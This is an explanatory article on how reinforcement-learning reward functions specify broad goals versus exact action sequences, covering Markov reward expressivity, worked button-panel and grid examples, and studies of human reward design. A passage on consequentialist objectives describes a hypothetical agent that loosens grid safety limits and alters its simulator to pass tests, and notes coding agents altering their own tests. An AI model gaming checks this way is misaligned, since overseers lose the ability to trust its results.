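# Reward functions for broad goals and for exact action sequences

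## How a reward function tells an agent what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. The rule that produces the rewards is called the reward function. If a designer wants a robot to reach a door by any route, the reward function can give 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else, though the robot may still take a long time to learn the task. It is harder to design rewards for an exact sequence of actions, such as two steps left, a turn and three steps right.

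A *state* is the information about the situation that the agent can use to choose what to do, such as its square on a grid. An *action* is one of the moves available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes in one run. In the standard setting, the agent receives a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step (the state, the action and the next state). A *history-based reward* can depend on everything that has happened since the start of the run.

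The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35. Since the environment or the policy may involve chance, the agent maximizes the average of this sum, the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \,\right]$$

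Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of steps and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which the reward function $r$ calculates from the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. If the run never ends, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that $\gamma = 1$ also works for runs of fixed length. An *optimal policy* has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy, and there may be several.

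A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because rewards matter only in comparison with one another. If a designer doubles every reward, the same policies remain optimal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) therefore treat rewards as a notation whose meaning is a preference among policies.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed in 2004 what became the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which quotes this statement, lists five axioms that a preference must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold with a Markov reward, but neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis itself. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) add in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that Sutton's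 statement began as a way to organize thinking, and that the field now presupposes it. They would keep rewards and stay open to other languages for goals.

### One number, two jobs

The hypothesis concerns what a reward can express, but in practice a reward also has to guide learning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that designers use one reward function both to evaluate an agent's behavior and to steer its learning, and that the best function for one purpose is not necessarily the best for the other. For a chess program, a reward for winning and a penalty for losing match what the designer wants, but the feedback is *sparse* because it comes only at the end of the game. An extra reward for capturing the queen makes the feedback *dense* and may speed up learning, even though the designer doesn't value capturing the queen for its own sake.

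Sorg compared a designer's score with the best reward for training an agent in a simulated grid of six by six squares, with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer's score gave 0.04 points for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, however long the agent lived. Fishing was hard to learn, because the agent had to pick up a worm, carry it past barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. For each lifetime, Sorg searched for the reward function that led a standard learning algorithm to the highest designer's score. The best reward changed with the lifetime. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, it produced agents that ate almost nothing but worms. From 26,000 steps on, it produced agents that spent about 12,000 steps learning to fish and then fished. At every lifetime, these agents outscored agents trained on the designer's score itself, by about 450 points for lifetimes above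 40,000 steps.

Practitioners often use separate objectives for evaluating behavior and for training the agent. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) uses an outer objective that scores a finished trajectory but plays no part in training, and an inner objective, the reward plus some added terms, that the agent maximizes. Adding such terms is called reward shaping. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asks a reward both to speed up learning and to avoid unintended consequences. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, warn that shaping terms tend to add the designer's ideas about *how* to do a task to a signal that should convey only *what* to achieve. That is good advice for a robot on its way to a door, but it has much less force when the designer wants an exact action sequence, because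 the actions themselves are then the goal.

### What counts as a task

To ask whether a reward captures a task, we need a way to define the task without using rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give three in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind but can send only rewards to a learner, Bob. They focus on what Alice might have in mind rather than on how she teaches it to Bob.

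Alice might have a *set of acceptable policies*, where every policy in the set is good and all others are bad. She might instead have an *ordering of policies*, which can also grade the bad ones. Abel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a textbook grid containing a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still forever. Or she might have an *ordering of trajectories*, which ranks individual runs of a given length. In their example, the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty. Either kind of ordering may be partial, so Alice need not compare every pair of policies or trajectories.

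A reward function *realizes* a task when its returns rank behaviours as the task requires. For a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must have the same expected return from the starting state, and every other policy must have strictly less. A looser version lets the acceptable policies' returns differ, as long as each is higher than the return of every unacceptable policy. For an ordering of trajectories, ranking them by discounted return must reproduce the ordering. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward realizes, assuming deterministic policies, finite environments and a discount factor that Alice cannot choose.

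A broad goal such as "reach the door" can be written as a large set of acceptable policies, or as an ordering of trajectories with two tiers, those that reach the door and those that don't. An exact action sequence is most naturally written as an ordering with a single trajectory at the top. It can also be written as a set with one acceptable policy, but only if some policy produces the sequence. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it can produce the sequence only if the state differs between any two steps that require different actions.

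### The button panel

For example, an agent might have a panel with two buttons, A and B, and make ten presses before the run ends. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences, and the designer wants exactly one, ABABABABAB. The buttons are deterministic. In different versions of the example, the state, which both the policy and the reward function read, may record nothing, the number of presses so far, or every press so far.

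If the state records nothing, a Markov reward can depend only on which button is pressed, so it consists of two numbers, $a$ for pressing A and $b$ for pressing B. If $a > b$, changing any B in a sequence to an A raises the return by $\gamma^{t}(a-b)$, where $t$ is the position of the press. This is positive for any positive discount factor, so AAAAAAAAAA has a higher return than every other sequence. For example, with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and no discounting, AAAAAAAAAA earns 10 and ABABABABAB earns 5. If $b > a$, BBBBBBBBBB is best by the same argument, and if $a = b$, all 1,024 sequences tie. No choice of $a$ and $b$ therefore makes ABABABABAB the only best sequence.

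If the state records the number of presses so far, the designer can set a separate reward for each of the two buttons at each of the ten positions, which makes 20 numbers in all. The right button at each position gets 1 and the wrong one gets 0. Without discounting, the return is the number of correct presses, so ABABABABAB has a return of 10 and every other sequence has 9 or less. Discounting shrinks the later rewards, but ABABABABAB still has the highest return because each wrong press loses some reward. The same method works for any of the 1,024 possible sequences, however irregular.

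If the state records every press so far, the designer can also give no reward until the tenth press and then give 1 only if the whole record matches the required sequence. This reward depends on the history, but it is Markov because the state contains that history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, finite-state machines that track events, as supplying enough memory to make a history-based reward Markov again. Recording every press takes more memory than other ways of doing this.

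| What the state records | States in which the agent must choose | Numbers in a full reward table | Can ABABABABAB be the only best sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | No |
| Number of presses so far | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Every press so far | 1,023 | 2,046 | Yes |

An eleventh press would add two numbers to the counting panel's table but roughly double the full-record panel's table. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason they focus on Markov rewards.

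So the same ten presses are impossible to single out, or easy, or easy and bulky, depending on what the state records. On the panel with no record two things go wrong at once, and it helps to pull them apart. The reward cannot rank ABABABABAB first, and no deterministic policy can perform it anyway, since an agent that cannot tell one press from the next will press the same button ten times. (An agent that flips a fair coin at each press will hit the sequence once in 1,024 runs on average.)

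In a puzzle from Pardo and colleagues, the problem lies only in the policy. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every remaining step. In a run of ten steps without discounting, jumping at the last step returns 1, never jumping returns 0 and jumping at once returns −8. The reward is Markov and ranks these runs correctly. But an agent that cannot see the time cannot wait nine steps and then jump, and if it must always make the same choice, its best option is to stay. Adding the remaining time to the state solves the problem. If the length of the run never varies, a count of elapsed steps is enough, and the counting panel provides one.

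### Existence, length, learnability and robustness

"Can a reward specify this behaviour?" combines four questions that are worth keeping separate, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different ones. Abel and Ho note that expressivity is only one way to judge a language for goals, and that much of the appeal of Markov rewards is how easily algorithms can work with them.

The *existence* question is whether any reward function realizes the behaviour, given the environment and the state. For ABABABABAB, such a reward function exists if the state counts presses, but not if the state records nothing.

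*Length* is how much the designer has to write down. It depends on the notation as well as the task. With a full record of presses, the complete table has 2,046 entries, but the same reward function fits on one line as "return 1 if the record reads ABABABABAB, otherwise 0".

*Learnability* is whether an agent can find the behaviour from the rewards it gets. That one-line reward and the 20 numbers of the counting panel score the same run highest, but they give an agent very different feedback to learn from. An agent pressing at random collects the one-line reward about once in 1,024 runs, whereas the counting reward gives it 5 points in an average run and ties each point to a particular press. Abel and colleagues ran a related test on their grid with the fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They computed a reward from a set of two very cautious acceptable policies and compared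 it, over 50 runs, with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. With the computed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward, it never quite did, but that part of the gap doesn't reflect learning speed, because the usual reward makes somewhat different policies optimal.

*Robustness* means that the reward still picks out the right behaviour when the surroundings change. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a realizing reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. A reward can also go wrong while staying well defined. Suppose ABABABABAB opens a lock, and a technician swaps the wires behind the two buttons. The 20 numbers still give the agent full reward for the same presses, although the lock now stays shut. That is a failure only if the designer cared about opening the lock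 rather than about the presses themselves.

The policy can also be brittle. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent sees both its location and the time. When the agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, the time alone determines where it is, so an optimal policy can ignore the location. Such a policy earns the full return on every ordinary run, but if something pushes the agent one square off its path, the agent will keep making the moves for the original path.

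## Why a short reward can state a broad goal

A designer who rewards a robot for reaching a door only has to describe the door. The walls and the robot's possible moves determine which routes lead there, and optimization finds one of the best.

Suppose the floor is a grid five squares wide and three high, with the door in the bottom right corner. A wall fills the middle column except for a gap in the bottom row. The agent moves one square at a time, and if it moves into a wall it stays where it is. Entering the door square earns 1 and ends the run, and every other step earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that takes $d$ steps to reach the door has a return of $0.9^{d-1}$, so shorter routes score higher.

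An algorithm that knows the layout can find the best moves by working backwards from the door. Let $V(s)$ be the highest return an agent can get from square $s$, with $V = 0$ at the door, where the run is over. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the square that action $a$ leads to. Squares beside the door get a value of 1, the squares one step further away get 0.9, and so on outwards:

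| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.59 | 0.66 | wall | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Middle row | 0.66 | 0.73 | wall | 0.90 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | door |

From any square, the best move is into the door if it is adjacent, and otherwise to the neighbour with the highest value. Rewarding one square therefore gives a route from each of the twelve starting squares. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the layout in advance, but it can estimate the same values from experience.

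From the bottom left corner, the best route is four steps right. If the gap in the wall moves to the top row, the reward function stays the same, and the same calculation gives a new eight-step route, for example two steps up, four right and two down. An agent that follows the stored list "right, right, right, right" takes one step and then pushes against the wall three times. Even with the gap in its original place, the list fails if the agent starts one square higher. A policy trained on the old layout also fails after the gap moves, so the agent has to plan or train again.

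### When the reward carries over

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to work out a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They considered the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The reward is also the most succinct definition in the grid example, with only one non-zero entry. A policy has twelve entries, and a separate action list for every starting square would take 38 moves in all.

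The reward is so short because the layout provides the rest of the information needed to choose actions. On the button panel, nothing about the buttons makes A a better seventh press than B, so the designer has to specify all ten choices. The counting panel's table of 20 numbers is longer than the sequence it encodes. No other notation would be short for every sequence either, since picking one of the 1,024 possible sequences takes ten yes-or-no answers.

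Transfer also depends on what the reward is based on. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox compares two rewards for an undiscounted grid. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, the return is minus the travel time, wherever the goal is. If only steps in a wrong direction give −1, the best routes are the same, but the reward is close to specifying a policy, because the designer has had to work out the right directions. Those directions become wrong when the goal moves.

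Even a reward that scores outcomes can fail to transfer between environments. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a program that takes the environment as input and outputs a policy. Ideally, one program would work on every input, but the paper gives a small example where it doesn't. The task is to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. One action always leads to the goal but passes through a bad state. The other leads to the goal without entering a bad state with probability $1-p$, but with probability $p$ the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. The second action is the right choice for any $p$ below 1, because the first never succeeds.

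Let the goal earn 1 and each step in a bad state cost $r$. Comparing the two expected returns, the slippery action comes out ahead only if

$$r\left(1 - \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\right) > p\gamma$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. With $p = 0.3$ the bracket is negative, so no penalty works. The slippery action then leads to an average of 1.5 discounted steps in a bad state, compared with one for the other action, so a larger penalty only makes the slippery action look worse. A designer could fix this case by giving the two bad states different penalties, but that requires knowing the layout. Littman and colleagues instead add a memory to the state, so that only the first bad state incurs a penalty.

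Transfer is even less certain for a reward inferred from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward inferred in one environment may have the wrong optimal policies in another, even if the two environments are nearly identical. The same can happen when the discount factor changes. This is because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the original grid, an agent that walks right along the bottom row might be earning 1 for reaching the door, or it might be avoiding a penalty on every move other than "right". After the gap moves, an agent with the first reward goes around the wall, while an agent with the second can push against the wall forever without penalty.

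### Routes that tie

The drawback of not specifying a route is that all routes with the same return are equally good. With the gap in the top row, nine different eight-step routes lead from the bottom left corner to the door, and each has a return of about 0.48. Without discounting there would be many more ties, because an agent that wandered for an hour before reaching the door would also get a return of 1.

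Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, give formal definitions for deterministic environments. They start from a target trajectory and call a specification correct if some optimal solution produces that trajectory. The specification is *underspecified* if another optimal solution produces a different trajectory. It is *overspecified* if it does single out the target but a smaller specification would too. The size of a reward function is the number of its non-zero entries. (A reward of zero everywhere is correct for any trajectory an agent can follow, which Rani and colleagues use to prove that some trajectories have a correct reward but no correct goal.)

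Suppose the designer wants the agent to take the route around the outside of the grid. The reward for the door is correct but underspecified, because eight other routes earn as much as that route. Two small penalties, on the middle-row squares to the left and right of the wall, rule out all eight. A third penalty, on the square to the left of the door, would rule out no more routes and would make the reward overspecified.

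Under these definitions, any tie counts as underspecification, even if the designer is happy with all nine routes. A tie is a problem when the reward leaves out a preference the designer has, such as avoiding a square with a wet floor. Rani and colleagues associate underspecification with unexpected behaviour, and overspecification with the milder risk of ruling out creative solutions.

### Can people write the short version?

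Rani and colleagues tested how well people without AI expertise specify behaviour. They asked 15 people to watch videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger and charging its battery. For each video, the participants wrote a goal and a reward function. The goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. The reward function was a table of points for taking a given action while a given fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions. The researchers expected participants to find goals easier than reward functions.

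Only 17.8% of the goals (8 of 45) were correct, compared with 46.7% of the reward functions (21 of 45). Four of the correct reward functions were underspecified, and excluding them lowers the figure to 38%. Most of the other correct goals and reward functions contained more than they needed.

The most common mistake was to list intermediate steps as end goals. A participant who saw the robot pick up the suitcase, carry it and put it down might include "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal. That is no longer true at the end, so the robot can't satisfy the whole goal. About 75% of the incorrect goals contained wrong additions, and very few had something missing. People were describing the procedure, which a reward function can accommodate better because it can give points for a fact that is true only for part of the run.

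Rani and colleagues ran two follow-ups. In one, animations in the videos showed when facts became false. In the other, which used only the suitcase task, participants assigned points to facts alone instead of to facts combined with actions. The gap between goals and rewards all but disappeared:

| Study | Participants | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
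| Main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos showing when facts become false | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Points for facts only | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The animations apparently cleared up much of the confusion about intermediate steps. Rani and colleagues conclude from the other follow-up that including actions had helped people write rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where rewards did better without actions, though on one task instead of three.

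Goals were still less work to write than rewards. In the main study, participants rated the mental demand of writing goals at 9.4 out of 20, compared with 12.7 for rewards, and took about 1.8 times as long to write rewards. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier to specify, and 11 found them more intuitive. Participants apparently also felt more successful with goals, although they made more mistakes with them.

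Another 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a given goal or reward function. They were right 93.3% of the time for goals and 91.1% for rewards. Mental demand and time taken did not differ significantly, but most people preferred goals.

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The samples are small, and the significance tests treat three answers from one person as independent. The tasks were deterministic and involved few enough facts for participants to go through them all. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to write out a list of actions, so the study doesn't show whether these participants, who tended to think in procedures, would have done better with one.

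### Experts and their extra numbers

Experience with reinforcement learning doesn't make reward design reliable. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 people with training in the field, most of them PhD students, to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it isn't hungry.

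Participants could have used a short reward that gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it. Yet 97% of them shaped the reward, using different numbers for the four combinations of hungry and thirsty. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions had the right optimal behaviour. Only 47% still did when the food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% failed to encode the task in general.

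The usual cause was that participants rated how good each situation was and forgot that the agent would add the ratings up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is plausible, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 at nearly every step, and the optimal policy is to stay there indefinitely. Published reward functions contain similar mistakes. Knox reports that seven of nine reward functions for self-driving cars gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to staying safely parked.

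Booth and colleagues also found that designers overfit rewards to one learning algorithm, so a reward works well with the algorithm they are testing and poorly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's earlier reward scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, and the final choice scored 1,031.

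The researchers also found support for this in simulations. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed under different learning rates and discount factors, and the rankings barely agreed, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, so differences between those rankings may not come only from learning. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, and the correlation in that comparison was still only 0.11.

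Later work has tried to give designers better feedback. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how often a reward function ranks pairs of runs the way a person does, on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 people chose between ready-made reward functions for the same food-and-water task, and access to the coefficient raised their success rate by 41%. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs when the designers had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when they hadn't. One group had six people and the other had five, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, as designers adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient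 and 50 times without it.

### Scoring outcomes when the agent is very capable

Leaving the method to the agent is most useful when the designer doesn't know how to do the task. For example, a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this freedom becomes dangerous as agents become more capable. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. An outcome can be a whole history of observations, not just an end state. A reward for pressing ABABABABAB falls outside the definition because it scores the presses.

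In a hypothetical example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes, much as coding agents have altered the tests of their own work. A designer can patch any one of these failures after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

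Their main theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a written reward must contain to be safe. They compare two uninformed agents. One follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. It is useless but mostly harmless. The other is highly capable but maximizes an arbitrary reward, and it may rearrange the world in ways that leave almost nothing the designer values. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $v$ set somewhere between the two. To reach the threshold, the written reward must carry at least this many bits about the true one:

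$$\frac{1}{p}\left[\, v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q} \,\right]$$

Here $q$ is the average true value that the capable agent achieves with the best arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. The factor $1/p$ appears because an outcome the designer approves of may turn out to be impossible, so the reward also has to identify alternatives.

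The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximizes the written reward perfectly, and that the designer fixes this reward in advance. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, and that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it can be achieved.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the values assumed. With $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent by supposing that identifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes.

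The independence assumption matters even more. A second theorem allows outcomes of equal value to be grouped and requires independence only between groups. Reaching the door then needs just two groups, arriving and not arriving. A capable agent can bring about either one, so $1/p$ is 1 and a few bits are enough. Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps much in practice, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are either all achievable or all unachievable. That isn't true of the routes to the door, where blocking one usually leaves others open. How much information the reward needs therefore depends largely on whether the things people care about can be summed up as briefly as "reach the door" or are more like a long list of unrelated items.

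Even where the bound is large, a weaker agent can be useful. A third theorem shows that, for any limit on the information in the reward, there is a reward and a low enough level of optimization that together do better than the uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies really are better than others. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping an agent close to its earlier behaviour or by stopping training early, which gives up some of the value the agent could have produced. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers might instead keep correcting the reward as they watch the agent act, but leave open when that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

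## Which behaviours a step-by-step reward cannot separate

A Markov reward scores one step at a time, and the return adds up the scores. Some tasks can't be broken into separately scored steps, however many reward values the designer specifies.

### One exact trajectory

In a deterministic environment, a simple reward singles out any trajectory that never visits the same state twice. Each step on the trajectory gets 0 and every other step gets −1, so the trajectory has a return of 0. Any other run from the same start must at some point take a different action in a state where only one action earns 0. It gets −1 for that step, and no reward is positive, so its return is negative.

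For example, a designer might want a robot to take two steps left, turn, and take three steps right. If the state records the robot's square and the direction it is facing, no state repeats, because the robot faces left on the way out and right on the way back. If the state records only the square, no deterministic policy can produce this sequence, because the robot has to step left from a square on the way out and right from the same square on the way back.

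When a run has no deadline, no Markov reward can make a trajectory uniquely optimal if that trajectory visits the same state twice and takes a different action each time. If the return from the first visit onwards is higher than the return from the second visit onwards, the agent would do better to repeat the loop between the two visits. If it is lower, the agent would do better to skip the loop. If the two returns are equal, skipping the loop gives a different trajectory with the same return.

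With a deadline, the best action in the same place can change during a run, because an agent near the end has fewer options left than it had on its first visit. In Pardo and colleagues' puzzle, the only optimal ten-step run is to stay put nine times and then jump, even though the agent is in the same place before every step.

Rani and colleagues prove a weaker result, that some trajectories have a correct reward but no correct goal. Their proof covers any possible trajectory without repeated states, including detours, which no goal can produce because the best plan for a goal is the shortest one. But their all-zero reward permits the trajectory without singling it out, so it is underspecified by their own definition.

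The reward of 0 and −1 singles out the trajectory, but it needs a separate number for each combination of state and action. Rani and colleagues' rewards are more limited. They add up points for single facts, so every action earns 0 in a state where no fact is true.

### Two acceptable sequences

Tasks that accept several behaviours are harder to express. Suppose the button panel counts presses and the run ends after two. The designer accepts AB and BA, but not AA or BB. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for pressing A and B first, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the rewards for pressing them second. The four returns are

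$$\begin{aligned} G(AB) &= a_1 + \gamma b_2, & G(BA) &= b_1 + \gamma a_2,\\ G(AA) &= a_1 + \gamma a_2, & G(BB) &= b_1 + \gamma b_2. \end{aligned}$$

Whatever the rewards are, it follows that

$$G(AB) + G(BA) = G(AA) + G(BB).$$

If AB and BA are both optimal, with a return of $M$, then the returns of AA and BB also add up to $2M$. Neither can be above $M$, so both are $M$ and all four sequences are optimal. Therefore, no Markov reward makes AB and BA the only optimal sequences.

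Abel and colleagues use essentially this example to prove their main theorem. Their environment has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. They compare the task to XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The theorem is that for each of their three kinds of task (sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of trajectories), there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can realize. Choosing a different discount factor or changing where the actions lead does not make the XOR task realizable.

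A panel with a single press has no such task, because the designer can give 1 to each acceptable button and 0 to the others, whatever the set of acceptable buttons. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every environment has such a task, although Abel and Ho summarize it that way.

In a summary of the work for a general audience, Abel and colleagues give a more natural example. A robot has to go all the way around a grid with an obstacle in the middle, in either direction. Both circuits pass through every square on the loop, so if both are optimal, either direction is optimal on every square. A robot that goes back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever would then earn as much as one that completes the circuit.

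The equation for the two-press panel also limits how a reward can rank the sequences. If AB is the only best sequence, each of its presses must earn more than the alternative, so BA must be the worst. The reward therefore cannot make all three wrong sequences equally bad. If each had a return of $x$ and AB had a return of $M$, the equation would give $M + x = 2x$, so $x$ would equal $M$. Of the 24 ways to rank four sequences without ties, only 8 are possible. On the ten-press panel, any reward that makes ABABABABAB the only best sequence must likewise rank BABABABABA last and give partial credit for near misses.

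### A free choice in every state

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal set of some Markov reward. A set qualifies if and only if it consists of every policy that keeps to a fixed list of allowed actions in each state, with at least one action on each list.

The proof that every such set is possible assigns a reward of 0 to allowed actions and −1 to all others. The proof that no other set is possible uses the fact that the reward an agent can get after taking a given action in a given state is the same under all optimal policies. Whether an action is optimal in one state therefore can't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another.

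The pair AB and BA fails this test. To accept both, the designer has to allow A and B at each press, which also makes AA and BB acceptable. The task "always go in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason, because a policy that goes left on some squares and up on others would also be optimal. A single deterministic policy always passes, since the designer can allow just one action in each state. A policy that relies on chance can't be the only optimal one. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

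The rule applies when "optimal" means best from every state, including states the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues compare returns only from the starting state, which makes another kind of task inexpressible. In one of their examples, two policies both keep the agent in the starting state forever and differ only in what they would do in another state. If the designer accepts one policy and rejects the other, no reward can express the task, because the two always have the same return. This hardly matters in practice, since the agent behaves the same way under both. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by defining preferences over what actually happens.

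On the two-press panel, the designer can allow A, B or both at each press. That gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ expressible sets out of the 15 non-empty sets of sequences. The nine are the four single sequences, the four pairs whose two sequences match at exactly one press, and the set of all four sequences.

For ten presses, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ expressible sets out of $2^{1024} - 1$, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of the other sets are arbitrary lists of sequences that nobody would ask for, so this comparison overstates how limited rewards are. The expressible sets include all 1,024 single sequences, but they exclude some tasks that are easy to describe, such as "press the same button every time", "press B exactly once" and "never press the same button twice in a row". In these tasks, the right choice at one press depends on the choices at other presses.

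### Letting good policies differ in return

A reward can express more tasks under the looser standard, which requires only that good policies earn higher returns than bad ones. For example, the designer might accept every two-press sequence except BB. No reward gives AA, AB and BA equal returns and BB a lower one. But if A earns 1 and B earns 0, the three acceptable sequences have positive returns and BB has a return of 0. Abel and colleagues use an equivalent example to prove that the looser standard allows more tasks.

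Only two of the 15 sets for two presses still fail: AB with BA, and AA with BB. The reason can be found in Abel and colleagues' proof of a later result. An agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving with each change. If it starts from an acceptable policy, every policy along the way must be acceptable too. Getting from AB to BA takes two changes, and the policy in between is either AA or BB.

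For longer sequences, the looser standard helps more, but most sets remain out of reach:

| Presses | Non-empty sets of sequences | Expressible if all good sequences must tie | Expressible if good sequences need only beat bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 255 | 27 | 103 |
| 4 | 65,535 | 81 | 1,881 |

(The last column comes from the known number of linear threshold functions, which are the yes-or-no rules that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off.)

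"Press B at least once" now works for any number of presses, with a reward of 1 for each B. "Press B exactly once" still doesn't work, because a single B in any position would have to earn more than no B, so adding a second B would raise the return again.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives an exact condition for meeting the looser standard. Each policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each state, on average and with later steps discounted. To get the policy's return, each frequency is multiplied by the corresponding reward and the results are added. A Markov reward can rank every good policy above every bad one exactly when no weighted average of the good policies' lists equals a weighted average of the bad policies' lists.

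With $\gamma = 0.9$, the lists for the two-press panel are:

| Sequence | A first | B first | A second | B second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| BA | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| AA | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

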